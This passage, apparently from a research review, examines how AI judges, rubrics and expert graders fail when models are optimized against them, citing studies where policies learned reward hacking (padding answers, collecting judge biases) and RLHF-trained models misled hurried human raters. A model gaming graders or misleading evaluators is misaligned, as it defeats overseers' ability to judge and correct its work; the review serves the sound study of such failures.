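A team that can't afford experts usually turns to one of two substitutes. The first is a panel of several strong models, ideally from different companies, that grade the same outputs. The team takes the majority verdict or acts only when the verdict is unanimous. As with ensembles of translation metrics, this reduces errors particular to one model but not errors the models share. The second is an AI judge that grades answers against a rubric written by experts. This can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion,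 or because an answer can meet the criteria and still be poor.

### Measuring undeserved credit with a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two kinds of failure separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge marking each answer against a rubric for that question. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

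Their main measure is the exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, 25 training steps after the last, they list the criteria that the training judge now credits but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and every panel member rejects criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%. The rate excludes credit the starting model already received.

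Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

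The high starting values reflect the weak judge's ordinary mistakes, so the rise is more informative than the level. In the medical run, the weak judge's score kept climbing while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so undeserved credit was accumulating. A rise could also occur without learned exploitation if real improvements ran out while the judge kept making random mistakes, but those mistakes would not push the training score steadily upward because they come and go.

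Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

The training judge gave undeserved credit when an answer met only some parts of a requirement (36% of cases), only implied what was required (35%), or stated something merely related to it (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A better judge thus seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, and the panel's members may well make some of them too.

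### Better marks for worse answers

Replacing the weak judge with a strong one did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three judges compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. The panel's average scores without the rubric, on a 1-to-7 scale, show where the trained model lost.

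| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including specific content, such as naming three symptoms or advising the reader to see a doctor, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight penalizes errors and unwanted content, the reversal was much weaker. The judges without a rubric preferred the original model on about 57% of the prompts where both methods gave a clear verdict. The HealthBench questions also differ in other ways, so the extra penalties may not fully explain the weaker reversal.

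No physician compared the two models' answers, so it isn't certain that physicians would agree with the judges that had no rubric. Those judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible for grading medical answers, but it also favours the original model.

### How easy points offset a missed decision

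*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar reversal and traces part of it to how the reward is calculated. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with an AI judge, then calculated two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

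Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote the criteria for both, and the same AI judge scored both. Expert-written criteria are therefore not enough to replace expert grading, since two expert-written lists can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers.

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum, so points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby gives 10 points for telling the parents to seek urgent care and 5 points for each of eight minor items, such as mentioning fluids. An answer that recommends urgent care and covers three minor items scores 25 out of 50, while one that omits urgent care but covers all eight minor items scores 40. A policy trained on this reward learns to write the second kind of answer, especially if listing minor items is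 easier than judging urgency.

A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases showed that real rubrics create this incentive. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. After training, the policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long text.

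The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. In the invented example, suppose the urgent advice is grouped with two of the minor items, and the other six minor items form two groups of three. If answer A's three minor items include the two in the urgent group, A now gets 20 points and B gets 30. B still wins, but adding the urgent advice would now raise B's score by 20 points instead of 10.

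Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single description, with a condition that voids it, raised the score to 36.8. Limiting answer length had little effect (27.1). Summing the criteria is therefore one cause of the damage, but the best remedy recovered only 38% of the loss. The damage also depends on the task, since with the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing.

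An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all of this marking, so the fall from 54.1 to 26.0 does not reflect grading by physicians. Strong AI judges can also reach opposite conclusions about a trained policy. When two judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. A team that used only one of these judges as its gold standard would have reached a confident conclusion about the science policy, but that conclusion would have depended on which judge it chose.

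### Errors that no criterion checks

Criteria can also miss errors that matter to a patient. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li et al., 2026) tested this with medical answers written by OpenAI's o3. Another model inserted a single error from one of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis or an invented study, and left the rest of the answer unchanged. This model didn't see the benchmark's rubric, so it couldn't target or avoid specific criteria. An AI judge then marked both versions against that rubric.

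Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. Five were doctors, and the others were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs, and on 84% when four types of error were excluded, such as overconfidence, that may harm a patient without changing the decision.

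The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, meaning the planted error left the score unchanged. Farrow and colleagues measure detection with a paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original scores higher plus half the share of ties. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench had the highest value, 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the version with the error did (twice the distance from 0.5).

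HealthBench's rubrics favoured the original answer in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Dosage errors and wrong numerical thresholds were among the types they detected worst, although the reviewers agreed that these could change a patient's care. A criterion for recommending the right drug can't detect a wrong dose, and rubric writers can't foresee every number that might be wrong. Stronger judges made little difference, as ties remained the most common result with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2.

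Extra checks caught more errors but also raised false alarms. When the team added a criterion for each known type of error, the judge detected 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The team also searched for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that had tied under the rubrics. The search flagged the planted error in about 78% of these pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified the original answers, so some of the flagged claims may have been real errors.

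Planted errors differ from the ones a policy picks up in training, so these detection rates don't predict how far a policy would go wrong. They do show that rubrics can leave many serious errors unpenalized. Training on such a rubric would not discourage those errors, and grading the trained policy with the same kind of rubric would not reveal them.

### How often AI judges agree with experts

Several studies compared AI judges with experts. Mahmoud and colleagues had experts mark about 3,200 criteria each in medicine and science as met or not met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used about 61,000 marks by physicians that come with HealthBench. Both studies measured agreement using F1, averaged over the "met" and "not met" verdicts. A judge's F1 for a verdict is high only if the judge gives that verdict in most of the cases where experts did, and experts usually agree when it does.

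Two papers describe automatic graders for olympiad proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofGrader, which gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme that awards points for particular steps, then takes the median of five gradings. In both papers, experts scored proofs from 0 to 7.

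| Study | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Panel members and experts | F1 of 79.4–81.3 out of 100 |
| | Strong training judge and experts | F1 of 80.2 (medicine), 80.1 (science) |
| | Weak training judge and experts | F1 of 76.3 (medicine), 74.5 (science) |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and physicians | F1 of 62 out of 100 |
| | Physicians and one another | F1 of 65 out of 100 |
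| Luong and colleagues | Average scores of 14 public models | Correlation of 0.96 (basic problems), 0.93 (advanced) |
| | Average scores of 170 internal models, advanced problems | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Ma and colleagues | Scores of single proofs | Average error of 0.93 points |
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans | Kappa of 0.297 |

These figures use different scales, so they can't be ranked against one another. Kappa, used for Goel and colleagues' research plans, is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two possible verdicts were equally common, a kappa of 0.297 would mean the graders agreed about 65% of the time.

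The correlations for proofs look much better partly because they compare each model's average score over 30 problems, so mistakes on single proofs largely cancel. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional solutions, and they advise keeping human verification. Without reference solutions or guidelines, the best model they tested put only 54% of proofs in the correct category out of four. ProofGrader was within one point of the experts on 78% of proofs, while two experts were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one of them graded.

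The high correlations are relevant because an overoptimization curve depends on averages. But the public models differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do. On the advanced problems, their expert scores ranged from 3% to 66%, with all but two models below 25%. A grader can easily separate such models and still fail to detect that a policy has become two points worse.

The lower correlation for internal models, 0.87 instead of 0.93, has simpler explanations than optimization, and the paper doesn't describe training against this grader. Optimization could still have played a part, since Luong and colleagues used the benchmark while developing those models. Agreement would fall if training or selection had favoured proofs that the grader overrates.

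A narrower range of scores could explain the drop in correlation from 0.93 to 0.87. If the grader's average equals the expert average plus independent noise, the squared correlation is the share of variance in the grader's averages that comes from real differences between models. With the same noise, the standard deviation of those differences would need to be only 30% smaller to produce the drop, which is quite plausible for successive versions from one project. The drop could also be due to chance, since with only 14 public models, a 95% interval around 0.93 runs from roughly 0.79 to 0.98. As with METR's models, only checkpoints of a single policy would isolate the effect of optimization.

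### Why agreement on ordinary outputs may not last

The F1 scores in the table are a poor guide to what happened in training. The weak training judge agreed with medical experts almost as well as the strong one (76.3 against 80.2), but the exploitation rate climbed to 65% only under the weak judge. The strong training judge also agreed with experts about as well as the panel's own members did. As with reward models tested on fixed pairs, judges with similar agreement can produce very different results under optimization.

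Mahmoud and colleagues measured this agreement on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with prompts and rubrics that weren't used in training. The experts didn't grade answers from the trained policies. The exploitation rates also depend on the panel being right when all three members reject a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues call the rates a lower bound because only unanimous rejections count, but treating unanimous rejection as a "not met" verdict gave an F1 of 80.5 in medicine, no better than a single panel member. The true rates could be lower than reported if the panel is stricter than experts about the kind of answer the policy learned to write.

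Training changes which of a judge's errors matter. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the score from an ordinary AI judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. They used the score without the bonus as the reference for quality.

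In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the reference score levelled off or fell. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at about step 116 for particular words, step 301 for a particular format and step 478 for self-praise. The policy sooner found features that good answers already tended to have, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. At step 400 of the self-praise run, a comparison of the two scores would have shown little difference. The bias was there from the start, but few answers triggered it until training made such answers common.

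The same could happen with ProofGrader. Ma and colleagues examined proofs that it graded differently from experts and found that it sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. A policy trained against the grader could learn to write more such proofs.

An AI judge's agreement with experts sometimes persists under selection, at least when selection is mild. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded all 464. This let the team calculate the expert score of best-of-n for every n from 1 to 16, producing one of the few best-of-n curves with experts as the gold standard. The average expert score of the proofs ProofGrader chose kept rising with n, reaching 4.14 points at n = 16, compared with 4.62 if experts had chosen the best proof each time.

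The choice of judge made a large difference. A version of o3 that marked proofs only as correct or incorrect reached 2.48 at n = 16, because it couldn't rank proofs within either group. Some methods that chose a winner by comparing proofs in pairs seemed to get worse at larger n. Without the marking scheme and reference solution that ProofGrader uses, a single grading by o3 was off by 1.68 points on average instead of 0.96, and it overrated the weakest proofs most. These results are encouraging for best-of-16, but they cover only 1.84 nats of optimization on 29 problems and don't show how accurate ProofGrader would remain under reinforcement learning.

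### When is a substitute good enough for choosing a stopping point?

Choosing when to stop training is easier than measuring quality, because the judge only has to put the peak in roughly the right place. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't create or hide a decline. In their science runs, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. A fixed bias can't explain that fall, but they acknowledge that an error that changes as the policy changes could.

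The best-of-n formula shows how much a changing error matters. Suppose expert quality follows *d*(α − β*d*), and the judge adds an error that grows as γ*d*, measured on the same scale. The judge's curve is then *d*(α + γ − β*d*), which peaks at

*d* = (α + γ)/(2β)

instead of α/(2β). A team that stops at the judge's peak loses a fraction (γ/α)² of the gain it could have had. On the steep curve from earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, experts would stop at n of about 12.

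| Growth of the judge's error (γ) | Judge's peak | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n ≈ 12 | 0% |
| 0.2 | n ≈ 25 | 4% |
| 0.5 | n ≈ 90 | 25% |
| 1 | n ≈ 1,400 | 100% |

A judge whose error grows a fifth as fast as real quality initially improves is therefore good enough for choosing n, even though its scores lead to an n twice the best value and overstate quality at every level. If the error grows as fast as real quality initially improves, choosing n by the judge's scores means stopping only after the entire gain has been lost. A team that corrects its judge with a few expert grades at each level, as described earlier, can estimate γ from how fast the corrections grow.

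Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence that a panel of AI judges can identify a useful stopping point when the training judge is weak. In the medical run, the panel's score and the HealthBench score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Both the panel and HealthBench scores came from AI graders, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement with experts would be.

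The team also found a signal that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge in medicine, stopping at the narrowest gap left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

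Both signals fail when the rubric is the problem. Under the strong training judge, the panel's score in medicine peaked near the end of training, so a team relying on it would have trained almost to the last step. By then, the panel's three models preferred the original policy when they graded without the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of a retrained medical run. A more accurate judge using the training rubric would not have caught this, because the important failures lowered the score by so few points.

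A panel of AI judges using the training rubric is thus a reasonable way to decide when to stop training if the main danger is that a weak judge misreads sound criteria. Grading without the rubric, or against separate criteria, tests whether the rubric leaves out something important. When these methods disagree, as they did in both medical studies, adding more AI judges of the same kind won't show which is right, so experts need to compare the disputed checkpoints.

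## When can expert grades themselves mislead?

Expert grades can mislead for the same reason that a reward model can, which is that they may leave out part of the quality that matters. The argument for using them as the gold standard rests on four premises:

1. Experts are able to detect the errors that matter.
2. They have enough time to look for them.
3. Their grades track the quality that users eventually get.
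4. Optimization has not favoured errors that experts miss.

If all four premises hold, a rise in the experts' grades means a rise in quality. A grader's qualifications support the first premise but give little support to the other three.

### Specialists checking claims in their own field

Even the first premise can fail. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD students check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each student wrote the research questions, in an area where they had published, and then picked the three reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims, the researchers hid some whose correct verdict they already knew. Most of these were sentences they had altered to introduce a realistic error, such as a misattributed citation. Students had to pass this hidden test to receive full pay.

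The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 known claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, because 120 were false. About 56 of their verdicts were wrong. Only 23 claims were true, so at most 23 of these errors were rejections of true claims. The specialists therefore accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims, and possibly almost half of them.

The specialists then reviewed the claims three more times, each time with the verdict and evidence of a stronger AI system, and ended at 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, they corrected 80% of their mistakes on claims the AI got right, but none on claims it also got wrong. Rechecking alone seems to have helped little, although the claims that both got wrong may have been the hardest. The specialists could usually recognise good evidence once they had it, but finding it was difficult, and a single claim could take hours.

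Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reader of a legal brief can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the brief shows that a precedent is missing. To find the gap, the reader has to redo the research. AI reviewers also struggle with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions. If a policy learns to leave out difficult material, experts' grades may not fall. This is another reason to have doctors write down what an answer must contain before they read it.

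### Convincing raters who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when graders have to hurry. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and another to write short programs.

For the questions, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, read the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

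| Before → after training | Questions, reward model built for the task | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first column, raters did worse than chance after training.

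These raters had limited time and were not necessarily domain experts. The correct answers to the passage questions came from three to five people who read without a time limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the risks of hurried grading than of what an unhurried expert would miss.

The programming result also depends on a proxy that resembled the raters' own checks. In a pilot, raters had relied on a few simple tests, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. Both the proxy and the raters missed errors that simple tests don't catch, so raters tended to accept programs that scored well on the proxy.

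Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training produces such models. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that in the question-answering runs, the policy received only 482 tokens of each passage during training and the reward model received none. Neither usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded good.

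Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer policy model that reasoned before answering. This time, proxy reward and accuracy rose together. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer policy model, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the missing text isn't the whole explanation.

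The original team replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that withholding the passage simulates judges who have no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human grading or correct the other two experiments. The error rates in the table still apply to the models the raters saw, but they are poor evidence of how much standard training misleads people.

Other work also supports the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common on one benchmark. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how optimizing on human preferences, including through best-of-n, can make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. How strongly this affects domain experts who have time to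 check responses is a separate question.

### Grading a plan before anyone carries it out

Giving experts more time doesn't help much when their grade is a forecast. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert ratings of research ideas about prompting language models with ratings of the same ideas after someone had carried them out. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of the ideas, and human researchers produced the other 19.

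The team randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, matching each person's preferred topics. The researchers didn't know where the ideas came from, and they spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper. A panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five per project. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Before → after execution | AI ideas | Human ideas |
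|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The AI ideas led on every criterion beforehand but trailed on all of them afterwards. Chance could explain the final differences, but not the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores. In most cases, an idea's early rating was only weakly correlated with its later one.

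Early reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and they seldom commented on missing baselines or weak experimental design. Changes made along the way explain little of the drop in ratings. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation, but excluding them didn't alter the conclusions. The later ratings also came from experts, though a different set, so they measure the outcome only indirectly.

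Most experts expected the trained model's research plans, discussed earlier, to lead to better outcomes, but nobody carried the plans out. Goel and colleagues say that doing so would be the ideal test but is infeasible for open-ended questions with no simulator. The experts may have been right, but the study can't show whether the plans were better or only sounded more promising.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared experts' judgments with benchmark results, which don't depend on reviewers. They showed specialists 45 difficult pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. Five specialists judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

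Individual specialists matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time, slightly more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The chance rate is above 50% because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The majority verdict did not detectably predict which idea worked.

Experts' approval of a method is also weak evidence that its conclusion is correct. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), expert reviewers found no major errors in most of 40 data analyses, including analyses that reached opposite conclusions about the same question.

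### How random and shared errors distort the curve

Suppose an expert reverses the correct verdict at random with probability *e*. A true win rate W then appears as

observed win rate = ½ + (1 − 2*e*)(W − ½).

If graders pick the worse answer 25% of the time (*e* = 25%), a true win rate of 70% appears as 60%. Some inconsistency is normal even among the best-placed graders. For example, the maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the changes that their projects had already merged. If *e* is the same at every level of optimization, the curve is flatter but peaks in the same place. If *e* grows because optimized answers are harder to grade, a rising curve can look like a plateau.

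When experts all make the same error, such as overlooking a flaw or marking too leniently, it biases all their grades in the same direction. The experts in the research-plan study marked rubric items leniently in this way. As with a biased AI judge, a bias that favors the optimized answers by a constant amount only raises the curve, but one that grows with optimization can hide a decline. The numbers below are invented.

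| | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random errors** | | | |
| True win rate | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Verdicts reversed at random | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Experts' win rate | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| **Shared errors** | | | |
| True win rate | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Undeserved wins, in percentage points | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Experts' win rate | 58% | 60% | 60% |

The experts' grades produce the same curve in both cases, even though quality rises in one and falls in the other. Adding more prompts would only make the estimate of 60% more precise. Having two experts grade the same pairs helps, because random errors make them disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is each expert's error rate. This probability rises from 18% to 44% in the upper half of the table, while a flaw that nobody notices causes no such rise. If the errors are random, taking the majority grade of three experts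 also reduces an error rate of 25% to 16%.

Low disagreement between graders doesn't rule out shared errors. In pilot work, Huang and colleagues found that a second expert from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the grades more accurate.

### Why fallible experts can still expose a bad proxy

Experts can reveal a divergence without being infallible, provided their mistakes differ from the proxy's. In the earlier model of regressional Goodhart, an output with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 when quality and the proxy's error both have variance 1. Now let the expert's grade be quality plus an error of its own, also normally distributed with mean zero and independent of quality. The expected grade for the same output is

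3 × (1 + *c*)/2,

where *c* is the covariance between the proxy's error and the expert's. If *c* is zero, the experts' average is 1.5, which is correct however large their individual errors are. If *c* is 0.5, the average is 2.25, so they confirm half of the gain that isn't real. If *c* is 1, they confirm all of it.

Doctors checking a proxy trained on the public's preferences are probably closer to the first case, while the students in the programming experiment were closer to the last.

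A fall in experts' grades is better evidence of a real change in quality than a rise. Errors that experts share with the proxy tend to raise their grades along with its score, and random errors only pull a win rate toward 50%, so neither easily explains a win rate clearly below 50%. Experts might still mark down a sound answer because its style is unfamiliar, so a team should read the reasons they give.

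### Testing the graders

A team can plant known errors in some answers and see whether experts catch them, much as Farrow and colleagues did to test clinical rubrics. The test should record both whether the expert notices the error and whether the grade drops. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments, but they changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

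The answers with planted errors should come from every level of optimization, because selection alone can change the share of errors that experts catch. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers contain an obvious error and 5 contain a subtle one. An expert who spots only the obvious errors catches 80% of the errors. If the proxy then filters out every answer with an obvious error, the same expert catches none of the remaining errors, even though the answers have improved. Selection starts to do harm when the proxy also favours answers with subtle errors.

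Planted errors can make experts look better than they are, a risk that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes for planted-error tests in general. Someone has to think of an error before planting it, but training may produce errors that nobody has thought of. Reviewing a random subsample for longer doesn't have this limitation.

Quick expert review can miss many wrong answers, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% figure, and the benchmark's makers later put the rate at 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 questions that found 16 reference answers to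 be incorrect or physically impossible.

In the medical experiment, doctors could spend an hour on each of 100 answers, 50 from a low level of optimization and 50 from a high one. The team could then use these slow grades to correct the quick ones, just as it would use expert grades to correct an AI judge's grades. If the correction is larger at the high level, optimization has probably favoured errors that hurried doctors miss.

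Later outcomes are the best check on expert grades, where they exist. A team can see whether merged code caused bugs or whether a research plan produced results. Medical advice is harder to judge this way, because a patient may recover despite bad advice.

### Outputs beyond the experts' own competence

Experts can sometimes judge parts of an output when none of them could judge the whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from experts who can only say that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer will match the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if the system picks that option on 10% of questions, its error rate is about 30%. This works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but a long proof or treatment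 plan can fail because of how its parts fit together, which experts who each check one part may miss.

AI assistance can extend what experts can check, as it did in *DeepFact*, but results are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts. People trusted the assistant more appropriately when they were shown search results and evidence, but relied on it too much when they were shown its verdict, explanation and confidence. In the two studies of *Confirmation bias* (2025), structured assistance gave human judges no overall advantage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

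AI assistance can also weaken the independence that makes experts useful. In the first assisted round of *DeepFact*, when the AI disagreed with a specialist's correct verdict, the specialist abandoned it about 17% of the time. If the assistant makes the same mistakes as the proxy, the experts will adopt some of them, and the proxy and expert score curves will move closer together without any gain in quality. The assistant should therefore come from a different model family than the proxy, and experts should grade a random share of the answers without it.
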